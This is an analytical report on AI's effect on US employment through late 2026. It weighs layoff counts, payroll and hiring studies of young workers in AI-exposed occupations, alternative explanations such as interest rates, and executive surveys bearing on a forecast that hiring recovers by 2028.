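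Crosby put unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 at 9% to 10%, more than twice the national rate. His age band matches an official monthly series for people with a bachelor's degree. Few people finish a degree much before 22, so most of this group left college very recently. The series isn't seasonally adjusted, and it tends to rise in summer when new graduates start looking for work. A rate of 9% or 10% is believable for a bad month, but a yearly average would be a fairer measure.

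The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a better-known unemployment rate for recent graduates, which covers ages 22 to 27 and was 5.8% in early 2025. Many people in that group have had several years to find work, so their rate should be lower than the one Crosby used. Neither number is evidence about AI without a comparison over time and with young people who did not go to college. Hiring Lab also found that some recent graduates were struggling to find work, which it linked to low hiring in general.

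### Counting announced layoffs

News reports about AI and layoffs often rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new jobs. The count covers job cuts announced by US-based employers, sorted by the reason each employer gives. The firm does not verify these reasons, and announced cuts do not always happen.

Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October. Employers attributed 20,992 of them, or 28%, to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They attributed 25,107 to market and economic conditions. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts for those months fell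 by 41% from 2025 to 2026, from 1,170,821 to 692,510.

More than half of that fall came from government cuts, which don't reflect business conditions. Government cuts dropped by 92%, to 23,794, so they must have been about 300,000 a year earlier, when the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce. In technology, where employers might be expected to adopt AI early, announced cuts rose by 16%.

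A few large announcements can dominate the monthly totals of job cuts that employers attribute to AI. These totals averaged about 16,000 from January to July and fewer than 3,000 from August to October, then reached almost 21,000 in November. AI's effect on work can't have fallen and risen that sharply within a few months.

Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, probably accounts for much of the November increase. That month it announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, both many times their totals a year earlier. If about 14,000 of those cuts were Procter & Gamble's and the company spread them evenly until the end of 2030, they would come to fewer than 300 a month. Because AI was only one of the company's reasons, counting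 all of its cuts as AI cuts would overstate AI's role.

*Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), the July JOLTS release, put layoffs and discharges at 1.7 million for the month. Employers announced an average of about 13,000 AI-attributed cuts a month in 2026, or 0.8% of that number. Even November's total would be only 1.2%. But all the cuts in Challenger's count come to less than 4% of layoffs, because most employers never announce theirs. A small firm that dismisses two bookkeepers after buying an AI agent, for example, wouldn't appear in the count. The true share of layoffs due to AI could therefore be well above 0.8%, although it is unlikely to be near 21%. That share would mean about 350,000 AI layoffs a month, and the official layoff rate could have stayed so low only if layoffs for other reasons had fallen steeply.

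Challenger's count of hiring plans is an even less useful guide to recovery. Employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people from January to November, 36% more than a year earlier, but about 72% of those jobs were seasonal. The rest averaged about 17,000 a month, while employers across the economy hire more than 5 million people a month.

### Whether employers blame AI for ordinary cuts

Employers have reasons to name AI as a cause of job cuts even when it played a small part. A company can present cuts to investors as progress if it says it is reorganising around AI, whereas blaming weak sales would worry them. Crosby similarly called AI "an easy answer". In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, rejected the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor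 data."

Challenger's totals are consistent with employers relabelling other job cuts as AI cuts, but do not prove it. Employers attributed about 88,000 more cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period a year before, while cuts for all other reasons fell by about half. Excluding government, cuts for other reasons fell by nearly 300,000, or more than a third, assuming that hardly any government cuts were blamed on AI. Employers could therefore have moved all 88,000 from other categories into the AI category without any obvious sign in the total. The numbers would look the same if AI had caused the extra cuts while the economy improved.

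A layoff announcement that cites AI is easier to judge if it says what work the AI will do. Outsiders can examine an insurer's explanation if it names the claims its software now handles and the number of people who used to handle them, but not if it gives only a percentage cut and a general mention of AI. Employers also have some reason not to mention AI, since it can anger staff and customers, which means that counts of layoffs attributed to AI could be too low as well as too high.

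Magrini's argument is strong against claims of mass replacement but weaker against the disruption Crosby described. Crosby thought companies were using AI to avoid hiring, and layoff counts don't include jobs that employers leave unfilled. About 3.1 million people quit their jobs in July 2026. If employers had used AI to avoid replacing 1% of them, that would have eliminated 31,000 jobs without any layoffs, more than twice the monthly average of job cuts attributed to AI in 2026.

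Jobs lost in this way would lower hires and perhaps openings, but so would anything else that makes employers cautious. Low layoffs therefore can't establish whether Crosby was right about AI, though they do show that companies are not yet dismissing large parts of the national workforce.

### Other explanations for slow hiring

Interest rates fit the timing of the slowdown best. Openings reached a record 12.3 million in March 2022 and then fell steadily as the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022 and 2023, according to the Associated Press report on KSL's site. The hires rate fell over the same period. Higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to expand and reduce demand for houses, cars and other things people buy on credit.

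Interest rates may soon be a problem again. One official measure of inflation rose from 3.6% in September 2026 to 3.8% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates after the weak November jobs report. If it does, hiring could stay slow through 2027, as Crosby predicted, but because of higher rates, which he didn't emphasise in August.

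Inflation also affects hiring more directly, and can either raise or lower it. Hourly wages grew by 3% over the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%. Workers became slightly cheaper relative to what employers sell, which should encourage hiring, but households could afford less. Restaurants and hotels are among the first businesses to lose sales when people cut spending, so the fall in real wages may have contributed to the November job losses in leisure and hospitality.

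Tariffs help explain the very weak job growth of 2025. The Associated Press attributed that year's stall to high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy. Uncertainty is a good explanation for both low hiring and low firing, because a company that doesn't know next year's costs has reason to postpone both. Payroll growth then picked up in 2026, when AI was more capable and more companies were using it. If AI were the main thing holding back employment, growth should have slowed further. But the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because it came from fewer people leaving their jobs, not from more hiring.

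Ageing and immigration restrictions reduce the number of workers rather than the number of jobs. In 2026 the youngest baby boomers turned 62, the age at which Americans can first claim a Social Security pension, and the Trump administration has restricted immigration. A shortage of workers would lead to more openings, fewer hires and low unemployment, which is roughly the pattern of October and November. But employers would also be raising pay to compete for workers, and Long pointed out that wage growth was the lowest in more than five years. A shortage should also help graduates, so it can't easily explain why many of them have trouble finding a first job, unless employers mainly lack people with skills or experience that graduates don't have.

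The best evidence in the national figures that AI is affecting hiring is fast economic growth with few new jobs. The economy grew at an annual pace of 4.3% from July to September 2026, far faster than employment. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, described a new normal in which rising productivity makes up for slow job growth. Companies would produce this pattern if they used AI to get more work out of each employee. But the boom in AI investment would also produce it, since spending on data centres adds a great deal to output and the finished centres employ relatively few people.

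Interest rates and trade policy can explain most of the fall in hiring, and a smaller labour force can explain much of the low unemployment. AI is still a plausible reason why hiring has not recovered, especially for entry-level workers, but national totals can't isolate its effect.

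## Studies of payroll and hiring records

Economists have tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't. In American payroll records, employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. AI is a plausible cause, but no study has firmly established that it is. The decline is also too small to explain much of the national slump in hiring.

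### How researchers measure exposure

Most studies start from O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the most widely used exposure ratings in 2024. They asked human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if an LLM could do that alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks:

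β = share of tasks an LLM can speed up alone + 0.5 × share it can speed up with extra software

If an occupation had ten equally important tasks, of which four were of the first kind and two needed extra software, it would score 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A high score doesn't mean that AI will replace the worker. If AI halves the time accountants need for a tax return, their firm might employ fewer accountants, or it might charge less and do more returns. The Anthropic Economic Index helps somewhat by sorting conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by task, and by whether people hand the task over (automation) or work through it with the model (augmentation). However, it covers only one AI company's customers.

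Exposure is a judgement about what AI could do, while usage data record what people already do with it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that many occupations rank differently on the two. A finding is therefore more convincing if it holds under several measures.

With a measure in hand, researchers compare changes over time, usually from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

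estimated effect = change among exposed workers − change among other workers

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It cancels out whatever affects both groups equally, so it can miss some of AI's effects. If AI made every employer more cautious about hiring, both groups would shrink equally and the estimate would be zero.

### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age.

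Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% from November 2022 to June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, there would be 1.10 of them for every one in 2022, but there were only 0.89:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so AI had not caused widespread job losses at these firms.

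The shortfall came from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed in every age group, and young workers' departures have slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If companies had been dismissing young programmers to replace them with AI, departures from exposed occupations should have stayed steady or risen. The gap in hiring rates, by contrast, opened after 2022. This supports Crosby's description of companies using AI for work they would otherwise have hired someone to do.

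Other researchers mostly agree about hiring. In a 2026 Census Bureau working paper based on government records, Tucker found that employers in exposed industries hired fewer young workers soon after ChatGPT's release. But some of that decline may have begun earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). On departures, one exception is California, where, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

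The kind of AI use matters too. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using the Anthropic index, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automation (a standard deviation is a typical difference between occupations). Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment among young workers and a small positive one among workers over 40. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

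Pay hardly differed between exposed and other occupations. Employers seem to have responded by hiring fewer beginners rather than paying them less, although ADP's measure of base pay excludes bonuses and shares.

The 19% figure describes ADP's clients and probably overstates the national shortfall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their sample against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional services, information and finance, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed occupations doing better than the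 rest. Part of the discrepancy arises because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey during this period. The gap therefore looks real in the industries that employ most office workers.

### The shortfall as a share of all jobs

A 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is a small part of total employment, even within ADP's sample. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the sample's jobs in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Young workers in those two groups therefore held about 4.2% of all jobs in the sample. The table starts from 10,000 jobs in that month.

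| | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Young workers in the two most exposed groups, November 2022 | 422 |
| The same group in June 2026, had it grown by 10% | 464 |
| Actual number in June 2026, after falling by 11% | 375 |
| Shortfall | 89 |
| All jobs in June 2026, after growth of 6% | 10,600 |

The shortfall is about 0.8% of all jobs in the sample. The same share of the nearly 160 million jobs in the US would be 1.3 million. The true number is probably much lower, because ADP's clients employ an unusually large share of people in exposed occupations. If the national gap were a sixth as large as ADP's, as the household survey suggests for 2022 to 2024, the shortfall would be roughly 220,000 jobs. The comparison also counts some people twice, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a home health aide lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the benchmark group.

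Even the high figure accounts for little of the national hiring slump. A loss of 1.3 million jobs over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026 is about 31,000 a month. In October 2026, employers were hiring roughly 750,000 fewer people a month than they would at the 2019 rate. The monthly hiring shortfall among young exposed workers must be somewhat larger than 31,000, because fewer of them were leaving their jobs too, but even 50,000 would be only 7% of the total. AI could still be reducing hiring of older workers, or of everyone, in ways that this comparison can't measure.

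This small share helps reconcile the payroll study with national data that show less disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale measured how much the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment, but the researchers found a broadly stable labour market, they wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Budget Lab's work in 2026 again found little or no relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, including in a study that adjusted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations.

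The Budget Lab's method is good at detecting mass replacement but reveals little about entry-level hiring. A shift of less than 1% of employment is hard to see in the monthly household survey it uses. If a firm fills a vacancy with an experienced accountant instead of a beginner, the mix of occupations doesn't change. The mix also doesn't show whether an occupation shrank because fewer people joined or because more left.

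AI may be adding jobs in some sectors. Johnston and Makridis, using US data up to 2024, found that employment rose more in sectors more exposed to AI. Beginners in those sectors could still do badly if companies that grow with the help of AI hire mostly experienced people.

### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested whether the employers that stopped hiring beginners were the ones using AI, which a comparison of occupations can't show. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements collected by the data company Revelio Labs. Their May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at about 281,000 American firms from 2015 to March 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They used an LLM to find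 131,845 such advertisements among nearly 200 million. The 10,433 adopters made up less than 4% of the firms but 16% of employment.

Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the rest, while senior employment at adopters kept to its earlier upward trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors at the same firm:

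estimated effect = (junior change − senior change at adopters) − (junior change − senior change at other firms)

This removes the effects of events that affect a whole firm, such as the loss of a big customer, and the result was again about 9%. At adopters, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations also shrank by about 7% relative to junior jobs in less exposed ones, but senior jobs in the same occupations did not.

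Reduced hiring was again responsible for the decline. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter after 2022, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in hiring as about 80%, but they divide by an average of 5.06 junior hires that appears to include all firms, most of them far smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, including about 15 juniors, so the fall was closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits their main result better. An average adopter had about 225 juniors, and a net loss of 2.9 per quarter for six quarters would reduce that number by 8%.

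In Denmark, employment of young workers fell in several occupations highly exposed to AI, as in the US, but *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots than at those that didn't. Hires and departures did not differ between the two groups either. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, customer support and software development. It linked their answers to government records of each person's job, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

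Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it. Adoption could therefore account for less than a quarter of the national decline of about 0.6 points in these occupations (at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points).

The two studies may disagree partly because they define adoption differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to rebuild the company's work around AI. About 40% of workers in the Danish comparison group had also tried chatbots at work, even though their employers did nothing to promote them. The Danish data also end before companies were using AI agents on any scale. Stricter employment law is an unlikely explanation, because Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily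 as American ones.

Another possibility is that employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Junior employment at the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger count as adopters began to fall in early 2023, when most of them had not yet advertised for an integrator. Their main comparison treats a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it placed its first advertisement in 2025. When they counted from each firm's first advertisement instead, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was down 8% after two years. They suggest that ChatGPT's release changed companies' expectations, and that companies preferred to reduce hiring immediately rather than lay people off later.

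If that is right, the Danish study could miss much of AI's effect. It would count a bank that had not yet introduced chatbots as a non-adopter, even if the bank had stopped recruiting trainees because it expected AI to do their work. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such behaviour would push their estimates towards zero. Revelio Labs tracks exposure and adoption separately for the same reason, according to the July 2026 edition of its *AI Labor Market Tracker*.

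Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that the fall in junior jobs may also prove temporary if companies overestimated what AI could soon do. Hiring would then return because AI had fallen short of employers' expectations, not because businesses had adjusted to it, as Crosby suggests. But AI agents can do far more junior work in late 2026 than chatbots could in early 2023, so companies that cut junior hiring early have less reason to regret it.

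### Other causes the researchers tested

Higher interest rates fit the timing of the national slump in hiring, but they don't easily explain why young workers in exposed occupations fell behind other young workers. Higher rates hit construction hardest, and construction workers are among the least exposed to AI. The gap barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, in a sample of firms that ADP had served since 2018.

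| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | ±7.8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Interest rates, remote job advertisements and college degrees | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

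The measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate rises affected software companies. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead examined how firms responded to unexpected interest-rate changes from 2015 to 2021. After a rise, firms that later adopted AI had not cut junior jobs more than other firms. This result is also reassuring but not decisive, because the unexpected changes were small compared with the increases of 2022 and 2023.

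Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same result when they left out technology firms or all computer occupations. They also traced the gap back to 2018. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost all of it by November 2022. These workers then lost about 17 points more, whereas a simple correction would have stopped once the earlier gain was gone.

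The earlier swing is still evidence against attributing the whole fall to AI. A 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline among young exposed workers became statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier decline mostly to causes other than AI. That timing fits the spread of the technology better than an immediate effect in early 2023 would, but it conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's timing unless employers were acting on expectations.

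A change in tax law might also have reduced hiring. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This made programmers more expensive to employ, but it can't explain a gap that persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap continued to widen.

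The researchers' answer on offshoring is less complete. Work that people can do remotely is the easiest to move abroad, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations that people can't readily do from home. Young workers in the more AI-exposed of these occupations, such as bank tellers and receptionists, also fell behind. Offshoring can hardly explain that for receptionists. But the same category includes bookkeeping clerks, whose work companies have sent abroad for years. The AI adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study are also mostly large companies that can easily use foreign staff. If a company adopted AI and opened an office in India in the same year, its records would look like evidence that AI had reduced hiring.

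Remote work might harm beginners even if the jobs stay in the country, because experienced colleagues find it harder to train them remotely. Lambert and Schindler found in 2026 that exposure to remote work could explain why juniors' share of hiring had fallen in AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found a separate link with AI. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and classified people by seniority, not age.

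Of the alternative explanations, education most weakens the case that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points and leaves it uncertain. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But LLMs are especially good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which education can't easily explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

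Slow hiring could produce some of the gap. Rodgers and Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have argued that young people's difficulties still come from the business cycle. Many people enter exposed occupations, such as accounting, only after college, at 22 or later, while a 22-year-old electrician may have been working for several years. A general hiring freeze would therefore hurt young accountants more than young electricians, even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though their figures for that age group are volatile.

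None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern, and only a combination could come close. AI probably explains part of the fall in entry-level hiring in exposed occupations, but the studies don't yet show whether it explains most of the fall.

### Whether the gap is still growing

Only the trend in the gap bears on when the disruption might end, and the gap was still growing in mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall at 15% in July 2025, and by the same measure it was 19% in June 2026. The gap widened by about 5.6 percentage points a year until July 2025 and by about 4.4 points a year after that. Because the figures are rounded to whole percentages, this difference is too small to show a slowdown.

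The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, updated in October 2026, gives a stronger hint of one. It reports employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds separately for women and men.

| Annual employment growth | Since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth of occupations | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
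| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

For women, the difference in job growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 5.8 points a year over the whole period but only 1.8 points in the past year. For men, it narrowed from 5.2 to 4.2 points. Young workers' jobs in exposed occupations still disappeared faster than before, and the difference narrowed only because the least exposed occupations weakened as well. This looks more like a general shortage of entry-level jobs than a fading effect of AI. The least exposed fifth holds only about 6% of jobs in the sample, so its growth rate can change a lot from year to year.

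Job advertisements give the most hopeful sign. In the September 2026 edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations was 29%, down from 40% in July. Over the same period, the number of firms adopting AI for the first time each month fell by 17%. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, and advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring because AI makes them easy to write and employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling.

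The data in the older studies end too early to confirm or refute Circana's forecast. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, and Hosseini and Lichtinger's stop in March 2025, when junior jobs in exposed occupations were still declining at firms that had adopted AI.

A growing gap in employment also doesn't mean that AI's effect on hiring is growing. Suppose 100 people a year start work in exposed occupations at 22 and stay until they turn 26, so 400 people aged 22 to 25 have these jobs. From the start of 2023, employers hire only 80 a year.

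| End of year | Young workers in exposed jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | 0% |
| 2023 | 380 | 5% |
| 2024 | 360 | 10% |
| 2025 | 340 | 15% |
| 2026 | 320 | 20% |
| 2027 | 320 | 20% |

After a single cut in hiring, the shortfall grows for four years as the larger groups hired before 2023 turn 26 and smaller ones replace them. This hypothetical shortfall is fairly close to the real one, which reached 15% in mid-2025 and 19% a year later. The real adjustment would be less regular, because people also join these occupations at 24 or leave them at 23. But a one-time fall in hiring of about a fifth in early 2023 could produce most of the growth in the shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues recorded.

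In the example, the gap stops growing in 2027 although employers are still hiring a fifth fewer beginners. Crosby could therefore appear to be right about entry-level jobs in 2028 even if hiring has not recovered. Comparing the hiring rates of young people in exposed occupations and other young people would be a better test than comparing the numbers employed. If the employment gap keeps widening well beyond 2027, hiring must have fallen further. If it narrows, employers must be hiring more beginners again, unless young workers in other occupations have started to do worse.

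The young people who were not hired will also get older. Someone who was 25 in November 2022 was 28 or 29 by June 2026, and the employment gap has begun to appear among people in their late twenties. In the sample that starts in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 7.4 percentage points behind the least exposed, though the gap was smaller and uncertain at the firms ADP had served since 2018. If entry-level jobs were lost in 2023, the gap among people around 30 should be growing in 2028, which would fit Crosby's warning about a missing bench better than his forecast of a recovery that year.

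## Employer surveys and other forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most large American companies expect to employ more people by 2029. Executives in the best survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms over the three years to late 2028. Nobody asked either group when hiring would recover.

### Surveys of chief executives

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 400 chief executives of large US companies and released the results on October 15, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, reported that 89% expected to add people over the next three years. Most expected to add few: 60% predicted growth of less than 5%, 26% predicted 6% to 10%, and 2% predicted 11% to 25%. Taking the middle of each range, and assuming no change at the other companies, gives the average:

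0.60 × 2.5% + 0.26 × 8% + 0.02 × 18% ≈ 4% in three years

The country's employers can't all grow that fast. Adding 4% to nearly 160 million jobs would take more than 6 million workers, and only 6.9 million people were unemployed in November 2026, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Large companies could still carry out their plans by recruiting from smaller ones, but that would not raise national employment.

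One version of Crosby's forecast requires payrolls to grow by more than 100,000 a month in 2028. The shortage of workers could keep payroll growth below that threshold even if AI had stopped holding back hiring. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* that economists think the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady may be close to zero. If the labour force stayed at about 170 million, a year of growth at the threshold would cut unemployment from 4.0% to about 3.3%.

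KPMG also asked how AI was changing companies' workforce strategies for the next two to five years. Of the chief executives, 53% planned cuts in some areas, up from 35% a year earlier, and 79% were hiring people with AI and technology skills, up from 64%. Three-quarters were reconsidering their requirements for entry-level jobs, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026). These answers don't contradict the 89%, because a company can cut bookkeepers, add engineers and end up larger. But KPMG's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Lichtenberg that "you've got to discount the percentages", though he agreed with their direction.

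Chief executives surveyed by KPMG were equally optimistic. ESG News' *Global CEOs Cut Economic Optimism, Boost AI and Hiring Plans* reported that 92% of those in its global survey of October 2025 expected to expand their staff. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reported that in March 2026, 55% of US chief executives expected AI to increase their hiring that year and only 9% planned to cut staff because of it. But hiring was weak in 2026, less than 2% higher than in late 2025.

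The consultancy Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange got gloomier answers about the next one to two years. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026*, 45% of chief executives were keeping staff numbers flat, up from 31% in 2025, and the share cutting junior roles had doubled. A third were shifting towards mid-level roles, where Crosby expects workers to become scarce. Flat staffing for a year or two, followed by growth within three, would fit his timing quite well. However, KPMG's respondents also expected growth within three years when surveyed in 2025, so their answer is weak evidence for 2028 in particular.

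### How much employment firms expect AI to cut

The most useful survey for testing Crosby's forecast is reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), because it asked executives about AI's effect separately from their general plans. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American answers came from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly panel of about 1,000 executives run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The panel's staff verify respondents' identities and don't pay them, which keeps out people posing as executives.

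The executives estimated how much AI had changed employment at their own firms over the past three years and how much it would change it over the next three. They chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. On average, the American executives reported a fall of 0.09% so far but expected a fall of 1.2% by late 2028. By their account, nearly all of the disruption still lay ahead as of the end of 2025. They may have underestimated the past effect, since people a firm never hired are easy to overlook.

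If the expected fall applied to every job in the US, it would total about 1.9 million jobs over three years, or 53,000 a month. Payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month in the year to November 2026, so a fall that large would greatly affect net job growth.

The expected job cuts would affect hiring much less. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them, and about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If the same share applied in the US, employers would hire about 35,000 fewer people a month, less than 5% of the gap of roughly 750,000 between current hiring and the 2019 rate. The payroll studies pointed to a similarly small share.

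The 1.2% figure is rough. Yotzov and colleagues counted every expected cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. Across the four countries, 8% of executives expected a cut that large, and the average expected effect was −0.7%. If those large cuts averaged 15% instead, the overall effect would be −1.3%. The survey also leaves out companies that don't exist yet, and the executives weren't estimating the jobs that might follow if AI lowered prices and raised incomes across the economy.

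Executives on the American and British panels have predicted their firms' total employment a year ahead fairly accurately, but they had no comparable record of predicting AI's effects, and their expectations were changing quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8%, and less than a year later they expected a cut of 1.4%.

Finance chiefs expected a smaller effect in the short term. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey chief financial officers every quarter, and 750 respondents answered the questions on AI, including 603 panel members in November and December 2025. The Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace* (2026) found little sign that firms expected AI to reduce employment soon. According to Fortune (2026), 44% of the respondents planned some AI-related cuts, but the cuts amounted to only 0.4% of jobs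 in 2026, or about 502,000. That is more than three times the number of AI-attributed cuts that employers announced from January to November, but that count omits most layoffs.

The same finance chiefs expected routine clerical employment to fall by 2 percentage points by 2028, HR Dive reported. They expected the share of technical roles to rise by 0.62% in 2026 and by 1.35% by 2028. If the second figure includes the first, they expected the shift to slow after 2026. This is one of the few survey results that point towards the easing Crosby predicted, although people may find it harder to imagine changes further ahead.

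### Why plans and hiring differ

Chief executives usually talk about how many people they will employ, while Crosby's forecast is largely about how many they will hire. The two are related:

hires = departures + change in staff

Suppose a company with 10,000 employees plans to grow by 1% a year. If 20% of its staff leave each year, it must hire 2,100 people. If only 15% leave because other employers aren't hiring, it needs 1,600, or 24% fewer. A graduate looking for a job there then has a worse chance, even though the company has carried out its growth plan in full.

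Plans also depend on expected sales. In the regular survey of finance chiefs in late 2025, the median company among 548 expected to increase employment by 1.7% in 2026, according to the Wisconsin radio station WSAU. National payrolls grew at an annual rate of about 0.5% in the first eleven months of that year. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the median company doesn't represent the whole economy and the survey excludes government. But a company can easily freeze planned hiring when a tariff or an interest-rate rise hurts its sales, whereas it can't quickly recruit and train people it hadn't planned for.

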